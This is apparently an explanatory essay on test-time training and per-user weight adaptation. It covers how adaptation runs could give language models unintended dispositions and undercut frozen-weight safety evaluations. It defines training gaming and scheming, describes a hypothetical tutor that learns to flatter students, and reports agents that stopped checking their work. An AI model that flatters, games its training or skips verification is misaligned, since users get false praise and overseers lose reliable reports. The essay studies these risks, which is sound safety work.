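# Test-Time Training and Per-User Weight Adaptation as Sources of Unintended Dispositions

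## Training, frozen weights and adaptation after release

A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training and usually stop changing them before they release the model. Test-time training and per-user adaptation change them after release. In test-time training (TTT), the software that runs the model updates the model's weights on the input at hand, before or while the model answers. In per-user adaptation, the software updates the weights on one person's messages, corrections or documents and keeps the result for that person. Both start from the released model, called the base model, and change it through an adaptation run, which is a short sequence of weight updates that people supervise lightly or not at all. The run is meant to teach the model something useful about a text or a person, but it might also change how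 the model tends to behave.

### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's weights determine those probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes pretraining, the first phase of training, as learning to predict what comes next given the opening of a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation.

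To improve a model's predictions, training uses a number called the loss, which measures how bad a prediction was. For next-token prediction the usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance.

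The program then computes the gradient, which tells it, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the step as

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $W_{t-1}$ stands for the weights before the step, $\ell_t$ for the loss on token number $t$, $\nabla$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. If one weight stands at 0.80, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step takes that weight to 0.78. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, usually averaging the gradient over a batch of tokens before each step.

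The formula does not require much text, though. Tandon and colleagues show this by removing a model's attention layers, which let it look back at earlier words, so that it sees only the latest token. They then let the model train on the text as it reads. It predicts the second token from the first, measures the loss and takes one gradient step. The weights now hold a trace of the first token, which can help with predicting the third. So the operation that trained the model can also run on a single sentence in a user's prompt, where it works as a kind of memory.

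Fine-tuning continues training from finished weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on plain-English questions paired with matching database queries, which raises the probability that the model gives to each correct query. Developers also use reinforcement learning at this stage, in which a person, a program or a second model scores the output and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Much of a chatbot's behavior, including its refusals, comes from these later phases. An adaptation run is in effect small-scale fine-tuning after release, often on data that no developer has looked at.

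### What the freeze secures

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freezing step is important but easy to miss. When a government institute tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, its findings apply to the public product only because the product has the same weights as the tested model. Developers do change their models, but in separate rounds. They collect feedback, fine-tune a new version while no one is using it, test it again and release it.

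The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that keeps learning after release. Its weights change each time a user accepts or rejects a suggestion, so by month six the evaluators' findings describe an earlier version of the model. The same weights encode CodeBot's training to refuse harmful requests, and nothing protects that training from the changes.

This argument rests on an invented case and doesn't measure how quickly a real evaluation would become outdated. According to the essay, such learning was also still some way off in leading models as of January 2026. CodeBot is a single model that drifts for all users, whereas the adaptation methods discussed here start every run from the same fixed base model. Evaluators can always return to that base model, and their results still accurately describe the start of every run, but they don't describe the model at the end of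 any run.

### Context, memory and weights

A model's behaviour can change a good deal while its weights stay fixed. The context window holds everything the model reads for the current answer. If a user uploads a tenancy agreement and asks about the notice period, the agreement stays in the context until the conversation ends. A text memory lasts longer. The product saves a note in a file outside the model, for example that the user is vegetarian, and puts it back into the context the following week. If the product instead takes a few hundred gradient steps on the user's old messages overnight, it changes the weights slightly and leaves no note to read. Those changes affect every answer, including those unrelated to food.

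Stored documents are easier to inspect and repair than weights. If a document misleads the model, someone can find it and delete it. The Oxford Martin essay argues that removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires editing the parameters themselves, which nobody knows how to do reliably. That is a little too strong for the methods here, since an operator who has kept the base model can discard the whole update, but doing so also discards anything useful the model learned during the run.

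*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on models that learn after release, classifies updates by whether they are legible, meaning that a person can read them, and bounded, meaning that they cannot move the model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. The post rates the risks as much more severe when updates are neither, but notes that both properties come in degrees and that researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes. It also identifies a weakness of text, because an agent whose personality is stored in a few files is easier to copy than one whose personality is stored in its weights.

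Test-time training also makes the distinction between weights and context less clear, because the weights can hold information that would otherwise be held in the context. Tandon and colleagues' method compresses a long document into the weights as the model reads it, so the model does not have to look back over every earlier word. Such a weight change may last no longer than an uploaded file stays in the context.

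### How long an update lasts

The shortest-lived updates last for one input. The model starts from its base weights, adapts to the text and answers, and then a reset discards the updated weights. Tandon and colleagues train their model for this pattern by treating each training text as an independent test that begins from the same initial weights. A reset keeps a fault from carrying over to the next user, but the fault can recur because the same input and base model will produce much the same run again.

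An update can also last for a session, such as an afternoon in which a coding agent works on one project. Updates then build on each other, and the model may train on some of its own text. When the model of Tandon and colleagues writes a long answer, it takes another gradient step each time its new tokens fill a batch (about a thousand tokens in their main experiments), then continues with the updated weights. Training on a quirk in the first page could in principle make that quirk more likely in the tenth.

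An update has the longest of the three lifetimes when the system stores it for one user and loads it whenever that person returns. It can grow over months of use, and any faults in it persist. Probably only the user is in a position to notice them, but the user has no unadapted copy for comparison and may like the change.

### The low-rank adapter

Storing a full set of weights for every user would be impractical. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give GPT-3's stored size as 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned copies would take 35 terabytes. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is the usual way to give many users their own version of one model.

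Most of a model's weights form matrices, rectangular tables that turn one list of numbers, $x$, into another, $h$. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W_0$ alone and adds a correction:

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, where the rank $r$ is small. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. $A$ first reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ then turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank one, the adapter measures a single feature of the input and adds a single fixed pattern to the output in proportion to it. Before training starts, $B$ contains only zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model. Gradient steps then change only $A$ and $B$.

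The adapter holds $r \times (d + k)$ numbers instead of the full matrix's $d \times k$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, for which the adapter holds 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and got an adapter of 35 megabytes. A hundred of those plus one shared model take up about 354 gigabytes, and a server can swap adapters while it runs.

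A small adapter can have a large effect on a model. Hu and colleagues trained adapters of 0.3 million parameters for RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. The adapted model scored an average of 87.2 on a standard set of language-understanding tests, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning, a figure they took from earlier work. These tests measure skill, so separate experiments are needed to find out how much an adapter can change a model's honesty or refusals. The phrase "the base model stays fixed" can also mislead. The weights in $W_0$ do stay fixed, but the user talks to a model that runs on the sum of $W_0$ and the correction, and the evaluators tested only $W_0$.

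### Dispositions and selection

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving. A coding assistant that learns that a team indents with tabs has learned a fact, but one that becomes more willing to agree with whatever the team's lead engineer asserts has acquired a disposition, which is likely to show in conversations unrelated to code.

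Training shapes dispositions by selection. The objective makes some behaviours more likely, along with whatever inside the model causes them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes this in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence its actions, often only in particular contexts. A pattern is selected when it gains influence. For example, a robot might have a circuit that makes grabbing more probable when rubbish is in view. If training rewards the grabbing, the updates strengthen the circuit. One could estimate the circuit's influence by disabling it and measuring how much the robot's choices change.

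Test-time training on next-token prediction needs no labelled data, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that this signal is available at test time for every token of a prompt. Each gradient step strengthens whatever in the model makes the actual next token more probable and weakens whatever makes it less probable. If a user pastes in a long email thread in which every reply flatters the boss, training on it will favour the patterns that predict flattery. Whether a model that expects flattery in a text then flatters its own user is a separate and harder question. Predicting a fixed text also selects for less than reinforcement learning does, since the model's predictions cannot change the text and it gets no reward for causing any outcome.

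The Alignment Forum post treats selection as a crucial but not overriding influence, because models stay close to what they were before. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded. This inertia should matter more in a run of a few hundred steps, where the base model should explain most of the resulting behavior. When a reader asked how learning after release affects the model, the reply was that selection then never ends, so anyone predicting a system's motivations has to specify a point in time.

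The two remaining terms, training gaming and scheming, concern a model that responds to its own training. Training gaming is behaving so as to score well in training for what the score brings, rather than because the model values the behaviour. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares it to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. He also counts a model that wants the score for its own sake. Scheming is training gaming, or hiding one's aims, in order to gain influence after the training episode. For Carlsmith, the episode is roughly the period whose consequences training actively pushes the model to optimise, and it need not match a conversation or a working day. He says a schemer must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, have goals that reach beyond the episode, and believe that scoring well now will bring it or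 other AIs more power later. Although he mostly has reinforcement learning in mind, he says the discussion largely carries over to models trained on next-token prediction.

In a hypothetical case, a writing tutor adapts to each student from the student's ratings, and after a month it praises every essay. Selection produced this disposition to flatter, since praise earned higher ratings. If the tutor knows that ratings update its weights and gives praise in order to get high ratings, it is training gaming. If it wants high ratings so that it can keep its present aims and act on them later, when it has more influence, it is scheming. The student sees the same praise in all three cases. By far the most likely explanation is selection alone, which requires no understanding by the model.

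### New chances for old problems

Before release, a company can choose its training data carefully and remove whatever seems to encourage bad conduct. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning after release amounts to another phase of training, with a different objective (doing well at whatever job the model has) and with data that, by default, nobody has selected for its effect on the model's values. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time. It also cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding the obvious marks of AI writing. Such training can favour a little deception even if nobody involved wants a deceptive model.

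Adaptation runs may well cause less trouble than the analogy suggests, because they are short, they start from a model that its developer has already trained and tested, and many end in a reset. The same post expresses cautious optimism that developers will get better at giving models a stable character that later training cannot easily change. But a risk too small to worry about in one run may be worth worrying about across a hundred thousand, and because every run shares a base model, a weakness in that model could appear in many copies at once.

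Unintended dispositions can already arise in central training, which every copy of the model inherits. Whether many short, lightly supervised runs give them new chances to arise depends mostly on how far a short run can move the model and what its objective rewards along the way.

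## Training on the input itself

Next-token prediction is the simplest objective an adaptation run can have, and TTT-E2E (for "end-to-end"), published by Tandon and colleagues in December 2025, applies it most directly. They designed the method to process long documents with less computation, and their experiments measure prediction and speed. But the method also shows step by step how an adaptation run changes a model's weights, and so where the model's dispositions could change.

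### One document, 128 gradient steps

In a standard language model, attention covers every earlier token, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E restricts attention to a sliding window of the most recent 8,000 tokens and relies on weight updates to retain information from older ones.

Suppose a user supplies a document of 128K tokens, about the length of a novel. The software splits it into batches of 1K. The model reads the first batch with its starting weights, $W_0$, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The software computes the cross-entropy loss at each position, averages the gradients over the batch and takes one step, which produces $W_1$. The model reads the second batch with $W_1$, and so on. In general,

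$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla L_i(W_{i-1}), \qquad L_i(W) = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t \in B_i} \ell_t(W)$$

where $B_i$ is the set of tokens in batch number $i$, $b$ is how many tokens a batch holds, $L_i$ is their average loss, and the learning rate $\eta$ and token loss $\ell_t$ are as before. Dividing 128K tokens by 1K gives 128 gradient steps, so the model answers with $W_{128}$. It can still see the last 8K tokens through attention. Whatever it uses from the first 120K has to come through the weights.

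The most direct method would take one training step per token, but those steps have to run one after another, and a single odd token can produce a gradient large enough to disrupt the weights. Grouping tokens into batches fixes both problems, but the weights don't change until the model has finished reading a batch. Until then, the model can use those tokens only through its attention window, so the window must be at least as long as a batch. When Tandon and colleagues tried batches larger than 1K tokens on a model with 760 million weights, its predictions got clearly worse.

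The batch size also means that a prompt shorter than 1K tokens never triggers a step. A safety test made of one-paragraph requests would therefore cover only $W_0$, not the updated weights the model would have after reading a novel.

### Which weights move

The model is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's representation separately and holds much of what the model learned in pretraining. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Tandon and colleagues froze the other layers because updating them in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. They chose a quarter by trial. In the 760-million-weight model, which has 24 blocks, updating the MLPs in the last one or three blocks gave too little storage for long texts, updating six worked, and updating twelve was no better. The last six blocks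 contain about 88 million updated weights, or 12% of the model. By comparison, the small RoBERTa adapter that Hu and colleagues trained had about 0.2% as many parameters as its model.

Training on new text can overwrite old knowledge, so each updated block has a second MLP that stays fixed while the model reads, as "safe" storage for pretrained knowledge. Tandon and colleagues narrowed the MLPs throughout the network to keep the total number of weights the same. The fixed MLP protects some knowledge, but it doesn't limit how much the other MLP's weights can change, and nothing in the method ensures that the model's behavioral habits are stored in the fixed one.

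### The outer loop

The updates above are the inner loop. They work well only if the starting weights suit them, and preparing those weights is the job of the outer loop, which runs before release. On each training text, the program runs the inner loop, records the loss on each batch just before the model trains on that batch, and averages:

$$J(W_0) = \frac{b}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T/b} L_i(W_{i-1})$$

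where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, so that $T/b$ is the number of batches. The program then adjusts $W_0$ to lower this average over many texts. Since $W_{i-1}$ is itself the result of gradient steps, the adjustment requires gradients of gradients.

The naive alternative trains the model in the ordinary way, which amounts to replacing every $W_{i-1}$ in the formula with $W_0$, and then updates the weights at test time. Weights trained to predict well without updates may be a poor starting point for them. Tandon and colleagues compared the two methods in a toy model without attention, on sequences of 128 tokens. Naive updating did only slightly better than no updating, while the version with an outer loop came close to a model with full attention.

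In the outer loop, the developer trains the model centrally on a chosen corpus. Unlike ordinary pretraining, this training scores the starting weights by how the model performs after later updates, and it is unclear what else that objective could favour.

### What the updates bought

Tandon and colleagues trained their largest model, with 3 billion weights, on 164 billion tokens of web text and then on books. Its loss stayed below that of an equally large model with full attention by the same margin at every length up to 128K tokens. Other designs that avoid full attention, such as Mamba 2, did worse relative to full attention as texts got longer. TTT-E2E also processed a 128K-token input 2.7 times faster than full attention on an Nvidia H100 chip.

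The lead is small in absolute terms. At 8K tokens, the 760-million-weight model had a loss of 2.805 against 2.827, so it typically gave the correct token a probability about 2% higher. The same modified architecture without updates scored 2.825, so the architectural changes explain almost none of the difference.

Much of the lead comes from the starting weights rather than the gradient steps. The lead is largest for the early tokens of a text, and it exists before the first step, when the two models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues suggest that ordinary weights must prepare for every possible continuation, whereas theirs need only suit the current batch, because later updates will handle later text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), a paper on a competing method, also reports an advantage before the first update,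 and in its comparison TTT-E2E didn't gain further as context accumulated. That comparison stops at 8K tokens, before the window drops anything, so it doesn't test the method on the job it was built for. But it suggests that, for short inputs at least, the training done centrally matters more than the updates made during the run.

Training TTT-E2E was 3.4 times slower than training with full attention at 8K tokens, the length used for most pretraining. Exact recall was also poor. When the researchers hid a passkey in 128K tokens of irrelevant text, the full-attention model retrieved it 99% of the time. TTT-E2E retrieved it 6% of the time, about as often as a model with only the sliding window. The weights seem to absorb what helps predict the text in general, such as its subject, vocabulary and style, and to lose isolated details. For dispositions, this kind of memory is more worrying than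 a note saying the user is vegetarian, because a document's general manner is closer to a disposition than any fact in it.

### Adding updates to an existing model

TTT-E2E as tested needs its own pretraining. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, looked for a version that could start from a finished model. They update only the last matrix in each MLP, the one that turns its internal activations into output, and they avoid running gradients back through the whole network. For each token, a small trained component builds a target from the embeddings of upcoming tokens (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). The update is then

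$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \, \hat{V}^{\top} Z$$

where $Z$ holds the activations for a batch of tokens and $\hat{V}$ the targets.

Feng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if one token follows another in a text, this update makes the second more likely when the first appears again and leaves other tokens almost unchanged. An earlier kind of target, which reconstructs the current token, doesn't have this effect. The update also doesn't depend on how well the model already predicted the token, so the tenth repetition of a phrase counts about as much as the first, whereas under cross-entropy the steps shrink as the phrase becomes familiar. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* uses a different target, the model's own internal state one position later, so what gets stored depends partly on how the model already interprets the text.

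To add the method, Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 35 billion more tokens. They compared it with a copy that had the same extra training but no updates. With the updates, accuracy on RULER, a set of long-document tests, rose from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64K tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128K, but fell from 96.6% to 96.1% at 4K. The software resets the updated matrices at the end of each document so that nothing carries over to the next.

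### When the model trains on its own text

When a model writes a long report or chain of reasoning, TTT-E2E takes gradient steps on the model's own words as well as on the text it is given.

Training a model on its own output with cross-entropy pushes it in no consistent direction, which limits the damage. Suppose a model opens 30% of its answers with praise. When an answer opens with praise, a gradient step raises the score for praise in proportion to 0.7 (one minus its probability). When an answer doesn't, the step lowers that score in proportion to 0.3. These changes cancel on average, since 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3, though any single run will follow what the model happened to write.

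The cancellation happens only if the software samples answers in exact proportion to the model's probabilities and trains on them with the same context the model had when it wrote them. Many products favour likelier options when sampling. In the extreme case, where the software always picks the likeliest opening, every training step makes praise less likely until it nearly disappears. A model that praised 70% of the time would instead drift towards praising everyone.

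Tandon and colleagues checked for problems by giving their 3-billion-weight model 8K tokens from a book and having it write another 8K. They then measured how predictable the new text was to another language model, Qwen-3-8B. It was more predictable than the full-attention model's text, and the roughly 20 samples they read looked reasonable. This is a limited test, as they acknowledge, because the model had no instruction training and predictable text may not make sense.

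Agents are a harder test because the text they generate also determines their actions. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own LoRA adapter and trained the adapter during the task. Every five actions, they took two gradient steps on the agent's latest message, the latest observation from its environment, or a short summary of progress. They reset the adapter after each episode (one attempt at one task). Sixteen agents ran at once on a shared base model.

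Wang and colleagues found what they call a repeated self-training loop. An agent that keeps making progress produces new text, and training on it can help the agent retain what it has learned. A stuck agent produces the same text repeatedly. If it keeps opening an empty drawer, for example, each update makes that action more likely, and so makes it more likely to appear in the next batch of training text.

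In their experiments, repetition rose early and stayed high in failed episodes, while successful ones kept producing new material. They also measured how far the adapted model's predictions had moved from the base model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Plain next-token training pushed it above 2.0 on failed episodes. The household tasks in ALFWorld, one of their two benchmarks, allow fifty actions, so a run there has at most twenty gradient steps. The measurement doesn't identify the kind of change, but it shows that a short run on a small adapter can move a model far from its base.

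Their remedy, agentic test-time training (aTTT), gives less weight in the loss to any three-token sequence that earlier updates already contained and leaves new tokens at full weight. This kept the KL divergence below 0.5. With the agent's own messages as training text, Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.7% of the household tasks with no training, 53.1% with plain updates and 55.7% with the remedy. The difference between the last two is about as large as its statistical error. Training more often, after every action, gave a success rate of 51.0%, almost the same as with no training.

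### Learning from wrong answers

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inner loss to attempts at a problem. Its system, TTT-Consolidate, collects eight attempts at a mathematics or science question from several models of varying ability, so the adapted model trains on other models' reasoning and possibly its own. The inner loop fits a LoRA adapter to all eight attempts by next-token prediction. The model then answers with only the question in its context.

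The inner loop makes the eight attempts more probable, whether they are right or wrong. The outer loop trains the adapter's starting weights so that this update leads the model to write a better solution. In one version the target solutions come from stronger models, and in another the model earns a reward for a correct answer.

Wu and colleagues tested this approach on questions where all eight attempts had reached the wrong answer, so a majority vote among them would score zero. On problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest, an adapted Qwen3-4B got 69.5% right, compared with 32.9% for the best method that read the same attempts in context. The wrong attempts did not clearly help, though, since the unadapted model scored 71.7% when it reasoned at length without seeing any attempts. Across all ten benchmarks, long reasoning was ahead by 4.5 points.

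They also checked whether the adapter was just storing answers. They took sets in which most attempts were right and swapped the final answers so that the majority answer became wrong, leaving the reasoning unchanged. TTT-Consolidate lost 5 to 17 points, while one method that read the attempts in context lost up to 64.

The inner loss did not produce more wrong solutions, even though it trained the model only to make wrong solutions more probable. This is the best evidence here that the inner loss alone doesn't determine how a run changes behaviour. The same gradient steps can have different effects from different starting weights, and the outer loop sets those weights. A developer who trains the outer loop carefully can benefit from this, but reading the text a run trained on may not be enough to predict how the run changed the model.

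### Context, weights or both

If the aim is only to learn from experience, the system could keep its weights fixed and put the experience in its context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared the options in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They gave Qwen3.5-9B a stream of 109 related tasks from four environments and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task.

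To store experience in context, the system replayed the agent's earlier attempts and their results. To store it in weights, the system trained a persistent adapter with either GRPO or SDPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of attempts that scored above their group's average. SDPO is a form of self-distillation that trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback. Neither is plain next-token training, so the study tests weights as a place to store experience but can't show how well TTT-E2E or aTTT would have done. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its context figures are for the context policy with the highest average.

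| Adaptation | Fixing code in one repository | Using file-system apps | Simulated laboratory | Repairing database queries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

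Context gave most of the gain. Adding GRPO raised the average by another 2.2 points here and by 1.1 to 6.3 points under the other ways of managing context.

The agent's behaviour changed as well as its scores. With earlier attempts in view, it stopped looking up things it had already learned, such as how an app's commands work, but it also stopped checking its work. On the database tasks it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. In another task it had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways and request $29.75 from each of three roommates. With context alone, the agent in one attempt requested $31.25 from each and submitted without checking the requests. After GRPO training, an agent with the same kind of context worked out the right amount and read back its requests before submitting.

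Skipping checks is an unintended disposition, and it appeared while the weights were fixed. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't develop bad habits, though clearing the context removes a habit that exists only there. Reinforcement learning appears to have corrected the habit because it rewards correct work. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the extra checking caused the higher scores, and they tested only one model.

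Wang and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. When they put the progress summaries into the agent's prompt, Qwen3.5-9B solved 49.3% of the household tasks, slightly fewer than with no summaries. Training the adapter on summaries gave 54.3%. The two studies used context differently, however. Wang and colleagues added a short summary to an episode already filling the prompt, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues carried whole attempts over to new tasks, where they could save the agent from learning the same environment twice. Weight updates look most useful where a text is too long to keep in context or where an agent loses track during a long task, while context currently looks stronger for carrying lessons from one task to the next.

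A text memory also allows quality control that gradient steps don't. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, built an agent whose weights never change. After an informative step, it writes down a lesson with a condition, a policy and a predicted effect, for example that it should check every constraint before it picks a search result. The agent can use the lesson immediately within that episode, but it carries the lesson into later episodes only after the predictions have come true in enough other episodes.

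With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this system succeeded on 57.8% of browser tasks and 88.1% of household tasks, compared with 37.9% and 73.5% for a method that trains the weights on majority-vote answers. A gradient step has no such probation period, because it blends every lesson in a batch into the same weights, and nobody can then hold back one lesson while keeping the others.

### What next-token loss rewards

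Cross-entropy loss rewards only accurate prediction, and its gradient on the correct token's logit shrinks as the model assigns that token more probability, from a magnitude of 0.98 at 2% to 0.05 at 95%. An adaptation run therefore learns most from text the model didn't expect. If a user pastes in a thousand polite customer-service replies, a chatbot trained to be polite will change little, but if the replies all promise refunds the company never pays, those promises will produce larger gradients.

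The loss has no term for truth, helpfulness, the user's approval or the result of an action, so it does not depend on whether the promises in the text were honest. Training on a fixed document therefore puts no pressure on the model to please a rater or bring about an outcome, but it also lacks the corrections that other training supplies. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct database repairs can discourage careless submissions, whereas next-token training on a log of careless submissions would make them more probable.

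How much training on the input changes the model's own behavior depends on whose words the input contains. Learning to predict an angry customer's messages is different from becoming angry, but some of the change could carry over because both use the same weights. When the input is the agent's own record of messages and actions, the difference mostly disappears, because predicting that text and behaving that way are the same operation. The stuck agents of Wang and colleagues are the clearest case, since the loss reinforced actions that had failed.

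Unlike a model reading a document, an agent can also change the text it later trains on through its own output. Each inner step still uses only the loss on text that already exists, so no step rewards the agent for making its future text easier to predict. These experiments measured loss, recall and task success, and experiments on honesty and refusals are needed to show whether the same few steps can weaken either one.

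## Reinforcement learning at test time

An adaptation run that uses reinforcement learning instead of next-token prediction needs a score for every attempt. In central training, the score often comes from an answer key. Someone who brings a new problem to a released model usually has no key, so some test-time methods measure how much the model's answers agree with each other, and others run a program that grades each attempt.

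### The majority answer as a pseudo-label

The best-known voting method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. The software takes a question without a known answer and samples 64 responses from the current model. It extracts the final answer from each, such as the number at the end of a mathematics solution, and treats the most common answer as correct. That answer is the pseudo-label. Each response then earns a reward of 1 or 0:

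$$R(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y_i) = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $y_i$ is response number $i$, $a(y_i)$ is its final answer and $\hat{a}$ is the pseudo-label. The weights $\theta$ then move to raise the average reward:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ R(y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

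Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to question $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled responses. The gradient term points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, so the update favours responses that agreed with the majority.

Zuo and colleagues use GRPO for the update. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Responses that disagreed with the majority have a negative advantage, so the update makes them less probable. They train on 32 of the 64 responses to save computation. Each run goes through a whole set of questions repeatedly, ten times for the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500 and 80 times for AIME 2024.

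With test-time reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, close to what the same model reached when it trained on the real answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The method worked on AIME even though the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of questions. About 92% of the individual rewards were still correct because the untrained model's wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so a wrong pseudo-label still gave zero to all the other wrong answers. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". However, the remaining wrong rewards all favour the same mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the loop that can follow, in which a popular wrong answer earns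 rewards, appears more often in the next round of samples and wins the next vote more easily.

### A vote between two behaviours

The same mechanism can act on behaviours. Suppose a model responds to a prompt by either answering directly (A) or asking a clarifying question (B), and the extraction step can tell the two apart. With 64 independent samples, the binomial distribution gives each behaviour's chance of winning the majority vote.

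| Share of samples showing A | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 3% | 93% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 55% | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| 60% | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When each response has a 60% chance of showing A, A wins about 93% of votes. If A wins and 19 of the 32 training responses show it, GRPO gives each A response an advantage of about 0.83 and each B response about −1.21. The update makes A more common, perhaps 61% next time, which also raises its chance of winning.

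To see where this leads, let $p$ be the share of A, $W(p)$ its chance of winning (counting a tie as half a win) and $z = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. If one ignores the division by the standard deviation, the average change in $z$ from one update is roughly proportional to

$$\left( 2W(p) - 1 \right) p \, (1 - p)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. At exactly one half it is zero, but this balance is unstable because a few extra samples of either behaviour make the next votes more likely to favour that behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so the change slows as one behaviour takes over.

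Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analysed a simplified model of training on a single problem, with a reward for agreement. Unless another term encourages exploration, training almost always settles on whichever answer was most probable at the start, even if, with more than two answers, its probability was below one half. A bonus for rare answers can prevent this collapse onto one answer. An exploration term that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it can't move a correct answer ahead of a wrong one that started as the most probable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, changes only how fast the collapse happens.

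Extra votes don't help with a wrong favourite either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the chance that a two-way vote misses the model's own favourite by

$$e^{-2m\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is the probability of the correct answer. For 64 votes and a 60–40 split the bound is 28%, well above the true figure of about 7%. With 640 votes it drops below three in a million. But if the correct answer is the one with 40%, those extra votes only make the wrong pseudo-label more certain.

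A behaviour that appears in 2% of samples on a prompt has almost no chance of winning the vote if the other 98% agree. It appears once or twice in 64 samples on average, and the probability of it reaching the 33 needed for a majority is about $10^{-38}$. Each time it appears and loses, the update makes it rarer. It could win only if the other responses were so scattered that two or three matching answers were enough.

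This is reassuring about dispositions that are rare on every kind of prompt, but a disposition can be rare on average and still dominate on one kind. Suppose an assistant flatters users in 90% of its replies when they share their own poetry, and never otherwise. If one prompt in fifty contains such a poem, flattery appears in 1.8% of all replies. During adaptation, flattery wins practically every vote on the poetry prompts, and its rate on them rises towards 100%. The overall rate rises only from 1.8% to 2.0%, which a test that averages over all prompts would probably miss. Adaptation would amplify scheming in the same way only if the model already schemed in most samples on some kind of prompt.

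### Votes on different prompts share the same weights

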